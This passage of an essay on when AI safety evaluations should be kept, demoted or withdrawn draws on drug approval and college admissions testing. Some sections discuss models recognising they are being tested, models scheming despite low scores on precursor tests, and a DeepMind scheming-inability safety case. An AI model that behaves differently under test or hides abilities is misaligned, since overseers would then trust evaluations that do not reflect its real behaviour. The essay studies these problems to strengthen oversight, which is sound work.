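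A delay in confirming a drug's benefit can itself be evidence of a problem with the drug. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, a study of 102 cancer approvals that were eventually confirmed, found that drugs took longer to get full approval if they had shown little benefit or raised safety concerns at first approval. It advises patients and doctors to treat a delay as a warning. Companies may hurry when they expect good results, but weaker drugs may also need longer trials.

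A required study is of little use if few patients enrol in it. The FDA approved Tavneos, a drug for rare autoimmune diseases, in 2021 on condition that its maker run a further safety study with 300 patients. Hilzenrath (2026) reports in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* that only 21 had joined by the autumn of 2025, when the drug had been on sale for four years. The FDA has since linked the drug to dozens of cases of liver damage, one of the dangers the study was supposed to examine.

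### What carries over to AI evaluations

An AI evaluation, like a test of people, needs validating separately for each use, and Prentice's work suggests treating each way of changing a model as a separate use. The equivalent of a drug is an intervention such as extra safety training, the evaluation score is the surrogate, and behaviour in deployment is the outcome. Prentice's first condition means that two models with the same score should behave equally well in deployment, however the lab trained them. Training that teaches a model to recognise tests would violate this condition, because it would raise the score without improving behaviour in deployment. So a test's success at predicting the behaviour of models that weren't trained to pass it is weak evidence that it will work for models that were.

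By analogy with trial-level validation, labs should check whether changes in a score match changes in real behaviour. Williams and colleagues did this when they compared Challenging Prompts with changes between ChatGPT models, but successive models differ in many ways at once. A lab could run a better controlled experiment by training two copies of a model that differ in a single intervention and randomly assigning users to each. For everyday faults, such as lying about a failed search, this would be close to a clinical trial, and labs could repeat it with many interventions.

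Accelerated approval offers a way to use a promising evaluation before that evidence exists. A lab could rely on the evaluation provisionally while a confirmatory study runs, with the study's deadline and outcome measure set in advance. Makena's history is a reason to recruit participants early. A trial of whether a model helps novices in a laboratory needs a control group without the model, which is harder to arrange once anyone can use it.

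Someone also needs the authority to end an evaluation's use against the wishes of those who depend on it. The makers of Makena and bevacizumab both disputed the evidence, and the FDA overruled them. An AI lab normally chooses its own evaluations, interprets them and decides when to drop them, so it acts as both company and regulator.

Medicine's trial-level validation doesn't transfer well to AI, because it needs many comparisons and labs release few models. With only five comparisons, a correlation of 0.8 between changes in score and changes in behaviour would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.28 to 0.99. Experiments on small models could supply more comparisons, but someone would have to show that the results hold for large ones.

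AI also changes too fast for medicine's timetable. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview two months after releasing Claude Opus 4.6, whereas even successful accelerated approvals took years to confirm. A drug doesn't change during its trial, but by the end of a study that long, a lab would be using the evaluation on models the study never covered. To be of much use, a confirmatory study for an AI evaluation would have to produce results within months, so it could only measure outcomes that appear quickly.

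The hardest limit is that no lab can release dangerous models at random and count the catastrophes that follow, whereas CAST's investigators could learn the drugs' true effect from 89 deaths among patients who had agreed to take part. Evaluations of catastrophic risk will therefore probably never get beyond the "reasonably likely" stage, and labs should describe them that way.

When the FDA withdraws a drug, patients stop taking it, but a lab that withdraws an evaluation still has the model and knows less about it. If a confirmatory study shows that a reassuring test doesn't predict safety, the lab also has to withdraw any safety claim based on the test and reconsider any decision to release a model or omit a safeguard that depended on it.

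## What happened when colleges dropped admissions tests?

Institutions can also drop a test that predicts fairly well. In 2020, most American colleges that still required the SAT or the ACT, the two national admissions tests, stopped requiring them. Many of the most selective colleges have since brought the requirement back, while the University of California still ignores scores when it chooses students. A shortage of data doesn't explain this disagreement, because colleges can compare large numbers of students' scores with how those students later did.

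### Fifty years of optional tests

Bowdoin College in Maine stopped requiring test scores in 1969. By spring 2018, more than 1,000 institutions had officially reduced the tests' role, according to a count cited by the University of California's Institutional Research and Academic Planning office (2020). The University of Chicago joined them that June, partly because it hoped to stop good applicants from assuming they needed an outstanding score. In December 2019, Indiana University let its campuses do the same because it thought school grades were a better predictor for many students, according to Higher Ed Dive. Then the pandemic closed test centres, and most of the remaining colleges suspended their requirements within months.

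Colleges adopted two kinds of policy. Under a test-optional policy, the college still uses the test in admissions, but only for applicants who choose to submit a score. Under a test-blind policy, the college retires the test from admissions by ignoring scores when it selects students, though it may still use them for other purposes, such as placing students in courses.

MIT was one of the first colleges to reinstate its testing requirement, in 2022, and Columbia was the last of the eight Ivy League universities to do so. *Columbia becomes last Ivy to reinstate standardized test scores requirement post-COVID* (Leton, Columbia Spectator, 2026) reports that a multi-year faculty review had found scores a useful indicator of students' success. Notre Dame announced in September 2026 that it would also reinstate its requirement (*Notre Dame to reinstate standardized testing requirement for fall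 2028 applicants*, Notre Dame News).

| Institution | Policy after 2020 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MIT | Test-optional | Required again since 2022 |
| Ivy League | Test-optional | All eight require scores or soon will; Columbia starts in August 2027 |
| Stanford | Test-optional | Required again, announced in 2024 |
| Caltech | Test-blind | Required again, announced in 2024 |
| Notre Dame | Test-optional | Required for entry in autumn 2028 |
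| University of California | Test-blind | Under review, with a faculty recommendation due by June 2027 |

These universities are prominent but unusual. FairTest, a group that campaigns against the tests, counted more than 2,000 four-year colleges that did not require scores for entry in autumn 2026.

### Why the University of California dropped the tests

A faculty task force reviewed the tests before UC dropped them. Its report, UC Academic Senate (2020), found that scores helped predict students' grades, whether they stayed and whether they graduated. Scores predicted first-year grades better than high school grades did, and the other outcomes about as well. Scores had become more predictive since 2007, while high school grades had become less so, partly because of grade inflation. Together, the two explained at most 26% of the variation in these outcomes (a correlation of about 0.51),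 but few methods of choosing people predict better.

The research office estimated that, among students who entered between 2001 and 2015, school grades alone explained 13% to 21% of the variation in first-year grades. Adding test scores raised that share by 5 to 11 percentage points.

Researchers disagreed about where that extra predictive power came from. Family income, parents' education and ethnicity explained 43% of the variation in applicants' test scores in 2016, but only 11% in their school grades. Jesse Rothstein, an economist at UC Berkeley, told the Regents, the university's governing board, that the SAT was like playing lacrosse because both identify students from advantaged backgrounds, who tend to get better grades at college anyway. Earlier in the same meeting, Julian Betts, an economist on the task force, had said that scores remained predictive after researchers took background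 into account, according to the minutes (UC Regents, 2020).

The research office's results partly support both. When it controlled for background, scores and school grades explained first-year grades equally well in the latest cohort, but school grades predicted graduation better. So background accounts for some of the SAT's apparent advantage, but not all of its predictive power. The task force also found that scores explained more of the variation among disadvantaged students than among others, which would be odd if scores measured only how privileged a student's background was.

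Whether the tests kept disadvantaged students out is a separate question. Black, Latino and Native American students made up about 59% of California's high school graduates but 37% of the Californians UC admitted in 2019. The task force attributed roughly three-quarters of such gaps to things that happened before admission, mainly students not completing the required courses. UC's application readers compared each applicant's score with those of others from the same school, and UC admitted disadvantaged applicants at higher rates than advantaged ones with the same score. UC also guaranteed places to 22,613 students who qualified on their combined grades and test scores but would not have qualified on class rank alone, and 47% of these students had low incomes or were the first in their family to attend college. But the task force couldn't say how many people had never applied because they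 expected their scores to count against them.

It recommended keeping the SAT and ACT while UC developed its own test, which would take about nine years. The Academic Senate backed this 51–0. PACE (2020), an analysis from a Californian education research centre, called the plan a waste of time and taxpayers' money and said the recommendations weren't rooted in evidence.

In May 2020 the Regents voted unanimously to phase the tests out. The president's proposal, UC Office of the President's *College Entrance Exam Use in University of California Undergraduate Admissions* (2020), cited the disruption of the pandemic, the cost of the tests to students, and their weak connection to the courses California requires, but didn't argue that scores failed to predict. The president also hoped that a new test would improve access and give schools useful information about their teaching.

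These reasons fit UC's 2002 principles, which required an admissions test to improve prediction, be fair across groups, match the school curriculum, and justify its expense and any social harm. A test could improve prediction and still fail the other requirements. A lab could also have a good reason to drop a safety evaluation that predicts well, for example if running it creates dangerous material or costs more than the decision is worth. The lab should state that reason, because if it says only that the evaluation is no longer useful, other labs may conclude that the evaluation predicts poorly and drop it too.

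UC planned two test-optional years and two test-blind years, followed by a new test for students entering in 2025. But in 2020 a judge barred even optional use of scores, in a lawsuit over whether applicants with disabilities had equal access to the tests during the pandemic. UC settled in 2021 by agreeing not to consider scores, then gave up on finding a replacement test. School grades became the main academic measure by default, even though the task force had warned that they were becoming less predictive.

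### Why studies of scores and grades disagree

Research at other colleges has produced different results. In 2024, John Friedman, Bruce Sacerdote and Michele Tine published a study of several of the "Ivy-Plus" colleges (the Ivy League, Chicago, Duke, MIT and Stanford). A Dartmouth working group that included Sacerdote and Tine studied Dartmouth alone. Both studies found that test scores were better predictors than school grades. Elaine Allensworth and Kallie Clark had found the opposite in 2020, using the records of 55,084 graduates of Chicago's public schools.

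| Study | Students | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Friedman and colleagues | Entrants to several Ivy-Plus colleges, 2017 to 2022 | First-year average 0.43 grade points higher with an SAT score of 1600 than with 1200; less than 0.1 higher with a school average of 4.0 than with 3.2 |
| Dartmouth working group | Entrants to Dartmouth | Scores explained about 22% of the variation in first-year grades, and school grades about 9% |
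| Allensworth and Clark | Chicago students who left school from 2006 to 2009 and went straight to a four-year college | School grades predicted graduation about five times as strongly as ACT scores |

In Chicago, a student's chance of graduating from college rose from about 20% with a high school GPA below 1.5 to about 80% with a GPA of 3.75 or more. Among students from the same high school with similar grades, a higher ACT score made little difference to that chance.

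Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of outcome to predict. The two 2024 studies predicted first-year college grades, while Allensworth and Clark predicted graduation. Nearly everyone at an Ivy-Plus college graduates, so neither test scores nor school grades could have predicted much about graduation there. Graduation probably depends more on attending and finishing work over several years, which school grades reflect better than a single test does. UC measured both outcomes and found that test scores predicted first-year grades better than school grades did before controls for background, and that school grades predicted graduation better after those controls.

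The students also differed. Most people at Ivy-Plus colleges had almost perfect school grades, so their grades varied too little to predict much (a problem called restriction of range). Chicago's graduates had grades ranging from barely passing to straight As. They also came from one school system, whereas Betts told the Regents that UC San Diego had received applications in two years from 14,000 high schools, which had different grading standards. Even within Chicago, though, students with the same grades had quite different chances of finishing college depending on their high school.

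The Chicago students also left school more than a decade before the pandemic, so their grades may have been more informative than today's. But few Ivy-Plus students have SAT scores as low as 1200, so the 0.43-point gap compares extremes rather than applicants a college would typically choose between. The two 2024 studies also share researchers and may share students, so they are weaker evidence than two independent studies would be.

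Dartmouth could reasonably require test scores while a college that admits most of its applicants relies on grades. A lab should likewise be careful about adopting the conclusions of another lab's validity study.

### Mathematics at UC San Diego

The strongest evidence for reversing UC's decision comes from UC San Diego's *Senate-Administration Workgroup on Admissions Final Report* (2025). Between 2020 and 2025, the number of new students whose math was below high school level rose from 32 to 921, or about one in eight new students. More than 70% of the 921 were below middle school level. The workgroup blamed the pandemic, grade inflation, the loss of test scores and the admission of more students from poorly resourced schools.

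*Math Placement Data and Early Math Courses*, a later document from the UCSD Department of Mathematics, gives the figures by year. The last column covers schools where more than 75% of pupils are poor, learning English or in foster care.

| Entry in autumn | In remedial mathematics | In any mathematics course below calculus | From disadvantaged schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.8% | 14.4% | 17.3% |
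| 2020 | 0.5% | 13.9% | 12.6% |
| 2021 | 2.5% | 20.2% | 11.9% |
| 2022 | 6.0% | 28.3% | 27.3% |
| 2023 | 7.0% | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| 2024 | 12.5% | 21.5% | 24.6% |
| 2025 | 11.8% | 16.5% | 19.9% |

The first test-blind class entered in 2021, and remedial placements rose fivefold that year, before the university admitted more students from disadvantaged schools. The increase fits the view that dropping tests did harm, but these students had also just spent a year learning online. In 2022 the intake from disadvantaged schools doubled, and 159 of the 199 additional remedial students came from those schools.

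The 2024 jump was mostly due to a change in measurement. The department had found that many students were failing precalculus, so it raised the standard for entering that course and created a remedial course below it. The department thinks a ban on calculators in the placement test, which some commentators blamed for the jump, had little effect, because the share of students placed below calculus fell that year. By 2025 that share was close to its 2019 level, although UC was still test-blind. But the remedial share was still far higher than in 2019, so the weakest group had grown.

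Two other facts make it hard to blame the tests' removal for most of the increase. Every UC campus stopped considering test scores, but campuses other than San Diego reported only a doubling or tripling of students unready for precalculus over five years. And according to a footnote in UC San Diego's report, the admissions process had never used scores "in a robust manner" even when applicants had to submit them, and the university had used them mainly to place students in courses. Restoring the old requirement might therefore have little effect unless admissions staff also gave scores more weight.

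The report makes a better case against relying on school grades instead. School mathematics grades correlated at only about 0.25 with placement results, explaining roughly 6% of the variation. In 2024, more than a quarter of the students in the lowest-level course had a perfect 4.0 average in school mathematics. The correlation would probably be higher among all applicants, because the university had already selected for good grades. But the department says that SAT mathematics scores have been the best single predictor of placement for over two decades, and it still uses them when students supply them after admission.

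The university's first attempt to fix the problem didn't work. For the 2025 class, it calculated a separate average for mathematics grades and used it to turn down several hundred applicants to courses that required calculus. The number of remedial students rose from 916 to 921. The working group then proposed a "Math Index", a statistical model that would estimate each applicant's chance of needing remedial mathematics from their courses, grades and high school. It planned to fit the model to the 2023 and 2024 classes and test it on the 2025 class.

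The model's designers saw that once the university used the index to reject applicants, it would never learn how those applicants would have done. They suggested admitting a small random sample of applicants without using the index, which the university's rules allow for up to 2% of admissions. Nobody had checked school grades this way when they replaced the SAT.

When an institution drops a test without choosing a replacement, the other evidence it uses takes the test's place. UC gave more weight to school grades, and Anthropic gave more weight to its staff's judgment after its autonomy tests saturated. The institution should check that evidence as carefully as it would a new test. A named replacement needs checking too, since OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro and later retracted the advice. UC's Senate is now considering Smarter Balanced, a test that California's public schools already give,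 as an alternative to the SAT. The 2020 task force had rejected it, partly over security concerns.

### Did dropping the tests increase diversity?

The Daily Bruin's *UC Regents hear research on standardized testing requirements, diversity* (2026) reports figures Rothstein presented in November. Between 2019 and 2025, the share of underrepresented minorities among admitted students rose from 22% to 26% at UCLA and from 20% to 26% at Berkeley. California has banned racial preferences in public university admissions since the 1990s, so the Supreme Court's 2023 decision against them doesn't complicate this comparison as it would at private colleges.

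But dropping the tests was not the only change, since the state had also funded efforts to bring in more students from disadvantaged schools. The admission rate to at least one UC campus for applicants from those schools rose from 58% in 2019 to 73% in 2024. Applications from California rose by 18% between 2020 and 2024, as UC would expect if the tests had been discouraging people from applying, though other things may have contributed.

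Studies with comparison groups have found smaller effects, but they concern test-optional policies. Christopher Bennett (2022) examined nearly 100 private colleges that adopted such policies between 2005 and 2016. Enrolment of underrepresented minorities rose by 10% to 12%, but this was only about one percentage point of the student body because these groups were small. Andrew Belasco and two colleagues had earlier studied selective liberal arts colleges and found no increase in diversity. Those colleges received more applications and reported higher average SAT scores, so the policy made them look more selective.

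Opponents of UC's decision predicted that UC would admit less-prepared students and that graduation rates would fall. UC San Diego's figures fit the first prediction, but the Daily Bruin's *UC Regents discuss standardized testing amid calls to reinstate requirements* (2026) reports that UCLA's retention and graduation rates have risen. Better support or easier grading could have raised those rates even if students arrived less prepared. Or the tests may have mattered less to graduation than their defenders thought, as the Chicago study would suggest.

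More than 2,000 faculty signed a letter in May 2026 calling for UC to require scores again for science and engineering applicants, and over 900 in the humanities and social sciences signed a similar one in June. At the November meeting, Friedman told the Regents that differences in scores reflect unequal schooling rather than bias in the test, while Rothstein argued that the SAT predicts by measuring students' background. Even if they agreed on every correlation, they could still disagree about whether a public university should use the scores.

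### The scores that applicants withhold

Test-optional policies let applicants see their scores before deciding whether to send them, a problem that test-blind policies avoid. The statistician Howard Wainer obtained the SAT scores of students who entered Bowdoin in 1999, including those who had not submitted them. Students who submitted scores averaged 1323, and those who didn't averaged 1201. The students who withheld their scores also had first-year grades about 0.2 points lower, so Bowdoin had missed useful information.

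A larger study of 33 test-optional institutions, published by William Hiss and Valerie Franks in 2014, found that students who had withheld their scores had an average college GPA of 2.83, compared with 2.88 for the rest, and graduated at nearly the same rate. Those colleges may have been good at judging applicants from other evidence, or the two groups may have chosen courses of different difficulty. Friedman and colleagues found a larger gap at Ivy-Plus colleges, where students without scores did about as well as students with an SAT score of 1307, a low score for those colleges.

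Withholding scores also distorts the averages that colleges publish. Leton reports that 61% of the students Columbia admitted in 2023 had submitted scores, and that their median SAT was 1540, up from 1505 for those admitted in 2019. If everyone who withheld a score was below 1540, only about 31% of all admitted students scored 1540 or higher, rather than half. The published median could rise even if the class as a whole did no better on the test.

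Applicants sometimes withhold scores that would have helped them. Dartmouth's researchers found that disadvantaged applicants often withheld scores that were below the college's published average but impressive for their high school. In a later paper, Sacerdote, Tine and Douglas Staiger estimated that high-achieving applicants from disadvantaged backgrounds could have raised their chance of admission from 2.9% to 10.2% by submitting their scores. The test-optional policy was meant partly to improve access, but it seems to have hurt some of the applicants it was supposed to help.

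AI labs that choose which evaluations to publish after seeing the results are in a similar position to test-optional applicants. Suppose a lab runs ten alignment evaluations and finds failure rates of 2%, 4%, 6% and so on up to 20%. The average is 11%, but if the lab publishes only the five lowest, readers see an average of 6%, even though every published number is accurate. Retiring only the evaluations with unfavourable results would have the same effect.

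In theory, readers can force disclosure by assuming the worst about every missing result. Anyone with a better result then has a reason to reveal it, until only the worst stay hidden. Test-optional colleges weaken this pressure by promising not to penalise applicants who send no score. The pressure on AI labs is weaker still, because a college knows that an applicant could have taken the SAT, but outsiders often don't know which evaluations a lab has run. To tell whether anything was missing, they would need a list of every evaluation, including those whose results the lab has good reason to keep secret.

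## What should decide whether an evaluation is kept, repaired, demoted or withdrawn?

Evaluators have few agreed rules for deciding when to stop relying on a test. For *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), Li, Tang and colleagues interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks. One of them updates his benchmark regularly and gives each dataset an estimated expiry date. The other four had not updated theirs since publication and had no plans to, partly because they lacked the time or money. One said he didn't really know whether anybody was using his. The five can't represent the field, since the sample is small and came mostly from the researchers' own contacts, but nothing in the published guidance suggests that they are unusual.

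### Seven reasons to deprecate a benchmark

San Joaquin and colleagues list seven criteria for "deprecating" a benchmark. Their partial deprecation is close to repair, and their full deprecation is close to withdrawal.

| Criterion | Problem | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Scores are so near the ceiling that further gains mean little | None specified |
| Contamination | Models have memorised test data | Repair may be enough |
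| Statistical bias | Unbalanced answers reward a shortcut, such as calling every sample normal in a test for rare anomalies | Repair may be enough |
| High annotation error rate | Too many of the official answers are wrong | Depends on how many |
| Task obsolescence | The task no longer matters, or models have solved it | Usually withdraw |
| Invalidated assumptions | A simplification behind the test no longer holds | Usually withdraw |
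| Semantic drift | The meaning of the task or its labels has changed | None specified |

The list contains no thresholds. San Joaquin and colleagues put those outside the scope of their paper and describe the criteria as "soft" guidance, which evaluators would refine over time, much as courts build up case law. The omission is defensible because no single error rate would be a sensible cut-off for every comparison. The paper cites a finding that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, contain errors. If every error caused the grader to reject a correct answer, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 93.5%. This hardly matters when comparing models that score 40% and 60%, but it matters a great deal for models that score 91% and 93%.

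A more serious gap is that failure to predict an outcome is not one of the seven criteria. Several describe causes of poor prediction, but a lab could check all seven without ever comparing scores with anything outside the test. The closest criterion is invalidated assumptions, illustrated by the "needle in a haystack" test, in which a model has to find one fact in a long text. Real applications often require a model to find several facts and reason about them, so a perfect score may not carry over. But a lab can apply even this criterion by arguing that the test leaves something out, without measuring how well the test predicts.

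Li and colleagues suggest another condition for retirement, that a benchmark's inputs have diverged systematically from real ones. This is useful but still only indirect evidence of how well the benchmark predicts. OpenAI took its Challenging Prompts from real conversations, and they still forecast poorly.

Labs therefore need an eighth criterion: the scores do not forecast the stated outcome well enough for the decision that relies on them.

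### When to review a test

Saturation is the easiest of these faults to measure, so it is tempting to build a rule around it. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 language-model benchmarks. For each one they compared the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the noise they would expect in that gap:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, and S = exp(−R²)

S is close to 1 when the gap is small relative to the noise. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an S of at least 0.7, which the paper calls high, and 14 of those had an S of at least 0.9.

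These counts depend heavily on how the researchers estimate noise. To stop a few very large benchmarks from dominating the results, they treat a test with n questions as if it had only √n. Suppose the best model scores 95% on a 400-question test and the fifth-best scores 90%. Counting 20 questions gives an index of 0.695, just below the 0.7 cutoff for high saturation. Counting all 400 gives less than 0.001, which they would call very low. When they checked the effect of using the full number of questions, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although the ranking from most to least saturated changed little. A lab could reasonably use the index to decide which tests to look at first, but it shouldn't retire a test for crossing 0.7.

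The study found that 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, and the upward trend was not statistically significant. (Age did matter in a statistical model that also accounted for other properties, as did the number of questions.) A lab that reviewed its tests every two years would therefore be too late for many of them. It would do better to check the spread of scores whenever a new frontier model is tested. Akhtar and colleagues also conclude that keeping questions private doesn't prevent saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had private questions, which is too few to tell.

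Almost all of the 60 are general tests of knowledge, reasoning or coding, and the index is harder to apply to safety tests because it measures how tightly scores bunch together, at whatever level. A lab testing for weapons skills would be glad to see every model score near zero, but the index could rate that test as highly saturated. Scores bunched near the top could mean that every model has mastered a dangerous skill. Saturation is therefore a good reason to review a test, but it doesn't determine what to do with it.

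Sometimes the review will lead to repair. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) objects to the habit of replacing a benchmark as soon as scores approach the ceiling. The team studied CORE-Bench Hard, which asks an AI agent to reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code and data. Once agents were solving nearly all the tasks, the team read the logs and found 15 task errors and 20 tasks with shortcuts. Weaker agents had rarely got far enough to encounter them.

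The corrected version was still saturated, with one agent scoring 100% and the next four 97.4%. But it was still useful for measuring other things, such as how much the surrounding software matters. GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% with one set of tools and 51.3% with another. The benchmark isn't a safety evaluation, but a lab that used only the second set of tools on a dangerous-capability evaluation would have badly underestimated its model.

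### A worked decision

Suppose a lab believes, before testing, that a new model has a 5% chance of being dangerous in some particular way. Its test has a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.9. The lab's policy is to release a model without extra protections only if the chance of danger is below 1%. All these numbers are invented. For 1,000 such models, the results would look like this:

| | Dangerous | Safe | Share dangerous |
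|---|---|---|---|
| Test raises an alarm | 30 | 95 | 24% |
| Model passes | 20 | 855 | 2.3% |
| All models | 50 | 950 | 5% |

A pass more than halves the chance of danger but leaves it at more than twice the limit, so the test fails as reassurance. To find out how good it would have to be, write p for the chance of danger before the test, s for sensitivity, c for specificity and t for the limit. A pass is enough if

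s > 1 − tc(1 − p) / [p(1 − t)]

which comes to about 0.83 here. Improving the specificity would barely help. Even if the test never flagged a safe model, it would need a sensitivity of about 0.81.

The answer depends a great deal on p, the number people are most likely to dispute. If the lab had started at 2%, a pass would have brought the chance down to 0.9% and the same test would have been good enough. If it had started at 20%, the test would have needed a sensitivity of about 0.96. This test can change the decision only if p is between about 0.17% and 2.2%. Below 0.17%, even an alarm wouldn't push the chance over the limit. From there up to 1%, the lab would release the model without extra protections unless the test raised an alarm. Between 1% and 2.2%, it would add protections unless the model passed, and above 2.2% it would add them even after a pass. A lab could therefore make a weak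 test look good enough by choosing a convenient value of p. It should publish the range of values it considers plausible, and not rely on a pass if the decision would change within that range.

Even after a pass, the chance that a model is dangerous is above 1%, so the lab has to add protections to every model. But it can't run a long human trial or an expert investigation on every model, and the test is still useful for choosing which ones to investigate. Investigating the 125 flagged models would find 30 of the 50 dangerous ones, whereas investigating 125 at random would find about six. The lab should therefore demote the test, using it to choose which models to investigate but no longer to make release decisions.

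Adding a second test of the same quality would not give the lab enough reassurance. Even if the two tests' errors were completely independent, passing both would leave a chance of 1.03%, just over the limit. Two tests of the same danger will usually share some blind spots, so the real figure would be higher.

Now suppose the test raised alarms for 30% of dangerous models and 30% of safe ones. A model would have a 5% chance of being dangerous whether it raised an alarm or passed, so the lab should withdraw the test. Evaluators can easily miss this fault when they report only how often an attack succeeds. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows that when an attack works on 90% of unsafe models, its success is strong evidence of danger if it works on 10% of safe models, and no evidence if it works on 90% of them. If it works on 85% of safe models, five failed attacks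 are weaker evidence of safety than one failure of an attack that works on only 10% of them.

### From findings to decisions

The table below extends the same reasoning to other cases. It lists reassuring and alarm uses separately because the same finding often calls for a different response in each.

| What the lab finds | If the test is for reassurance | If the test is an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| It predicts well enough for this use and improves on other evidence | Keep until its expiry date | Keep |
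| It predicts well but adds nothing to other evidence | Withdraw, unless it is a cheap backup | Withdraw, unless it is a cheap backup |
| It has faults that the lab can repair | Suspend the safety claim, repair the test and check it again | Keep running it during the repair |
| Nobody knows how well it predicts | Demote to alarm use | Keep if the lab can afford to follow up its alarms |
| It misses too many dangerous models | Demote to alarm use | Keep if an alarm still makes danger more likely |
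| It flags safe and dangerous models equally often | Withdraw | Withdraw |
| A successor predicts better for this use | Base the claim on the successor | Withdraw once the successor catches what the old test caught |

How well an evaluation must predict depends on how bad each kind of error is. A lab that adds protections whenever the chance of danger exceeds 1% is in effect treating a missed danger as 99 times as bad as protecting a safe model needlessly. If it thought a missed danger was about 1,000 times as bad, its limit should be about 0.1%, and the test in the example would need a sensitivity above 0.98. For a danger such as a pandemic, the ratio could be far higher, and probably no current evaluation could meet the resulting standard by itself.

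If a crude evaluation is a lab's only warning of some danger, the lab has good reason to keep it. But the lack of a better test is no reason to keep treating a pass as reassurance if it doesn't show that the model is safe.

Under these rules, OpenAI would stop using Challenging Prompts to forecast rates of misbehaviour, keep them for stress testing, and rewrite the extremism prompts that no model fails. Low scores on Apollo's scheming precursors would no longer count as reassurance, because some models with low scores schemed anyway. Nobody knows how well OpenAI's DNA-design test predicts, so Astra's low score on it would not count as reassurance either, although a very high score would still be worth investigating.

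### Writing the conditions down first

A lab can follow such rules more easily if it has said beforehand what would make it stop trusting a test. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to publish the assumptions behind their evaluations, justify them and submit them to outside experts. For an existing model, the main assumptions are that evaluators have considered every route to harm, that a model that fails the test can't do the dangerous thing, and that evaluators have drawn out the model's full abilities. Forecasts about future models require further assumptions, for instance that evaluators are tracking every change in data, design and training that could make the next model more capable.

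Once a developer publishes an assumption, outsiders can try to refute it. Google DeepMind argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, because doing so would require both awareness of its own situation and the stealth of a top human expert. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), an outside review, looked for counterexamples. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In 2024, a bad update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. Both disasters took only access to an important system and a failure of ordinary checks, with no stealth involved.

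Both were accidents, so they don't prove that a scheming model could do the same without anyone noticing its intentions first. But they weaken the claim that severe harm requires expert stealth. If that claim is wrong, a low score on a stealth test doesn't show that the model can't cause severe harm, and the lab would have to demote the test even if it measures stealth perfectly.

The reviewers also wanted developers to justify how long a safety case remains valid and to say what observed behaviour would invalidate it. They pointed out that the argument depends on models lacking certain abilities, some of which developers are trying to build because a model that understands its situation is a more useful product. Google DeepMind assumed that if a model stayed below an alert threshold, models developed before the next regular round of testing would stay below the dangerous level too. That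 assumption becomes less safe as models improve faster.

For each assumption, labs should therefore specify a result that would trigger a review. For example, before an alignment evaluation, a lab could write that a low rate of misbehaviour won't count as reassurance if the model recognises the test in more than 5% of runs. Apollo's results for Astra, where awareness reached 50.6% at one setting, would have triggered that rule, and Apollo would not have had to explain afterwards why a good result gave little reassurance.

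The lab should also set its thresholds before it sees the scores. Sometimes it will learn that a threshold was wrong, as Anthropic said it had when it lowered the warning level on its virus-protocol trial. A sensible compromise is to report the current model's results under both thresholds, so readers can see whether the change affected the conclusion, and to use only the new threshold from the next model onward.

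An expiry date requires somebody to argue for keeping a test, which would otherwise stay in use until somebody took the trouble to argue against it. The date should apply only to using the test as evidence that a model is safe, because otherwise a lab could lose a test that still detects danger just because nobody had renewed it. A reasonable rule would end this use after six months, or as soon as the lab substantially changes how it trains its models, unless fresh evidence supports renewal. The six months are a matter of judgment, and labs release models so often that even this period could span several releases.

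### Objections to strict rules

Labs will seldom have enough data to estimate precisely how well a test works, but a small study can still disqualify a bad test that is used for reassurance, even though it can't qualify a good one. If a test's sensitivity must exceed 0.83, for example, evaluators would need to try it on 17 known dangerous models to be 95% confident that it passes, even if it caught every one. If it missed three out of five, they could already conclude with the same confidence that it fails. Evaluators can also create some of the cases they need by training models to have a harmless stand-in for the dangerous ability and to hide it, though a test that catches those models might still miss one that learned to hide something by itself.

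Small studies will also disqualify some good tests by chance. That would be a serious problem if the lab withdrew those tests, but demoting them does much less harm because the lab keeps their scores and can restore their role if later evidence supports doing so.

Strict rules could also remove the only warning a lab has. *Measurement Without Validity* discusses three psychiatrists who rated the safety of chatbots' responses about mental health and hardly agreed with one another, with a reliability between 0.09 and 0.30. The paper argues for a better definition of the concept, "not withdrawal". This is good advice for researchers, and it is compatible with demotion. While they work on the definition, a company shouldn't use such ratings to claim that its chatbot is safe, but a response that alarms even one psychiatrist is still worth reading.

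Demotion only partly answers this objection, because a test that no longer affects releases may lose its staff and budget, and people may stop reading its results. A lab that demotes its only test for a risk should name someone who has to respond when that test shows a problem.

*Measurement Without Validity* also warns that fixed thresholds can turn into compliance checkboxes. A lab might reach a required reliability of 0.80 and stop asking whether the test measures the right thing. A lab could also fill in every row of the decision table with weak evidence, so these rules can't prevent bad decisions, although they make them easier to spot.

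Perhaps the greatest risk is that labs will use the rules to get rid of tests that give unwelcome results. Every test has faults, and a lab that looks for them only after an alarming result will find some. One safeguard is to require evidence of a fault from a source other than the model that triggered the alarm. Another is to review all the tests for a given danger together, so that reassuring tests get the same scrutiny as alarming ones. Outsiders could also compare how often a lab retires tests after high scores and after low ones. A large difference wouldn't prove bad faith, because saturation can be a legitimate reason to retire a test and also comes with high scores, but it would justify a closer look.

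### Who should have to prove what

When a lab uses an evaluation result as evidence that a model is safe, the lab should have to show that the evaluation is valid. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that highly consequential release decisions depend partly on evaluations whose validity is hard to judge. If critics had to prove an evaluation invalid, every evaluation that nobody had checked would count as evidence of safety. The lab also holds most of the data and has an interest in the answer.

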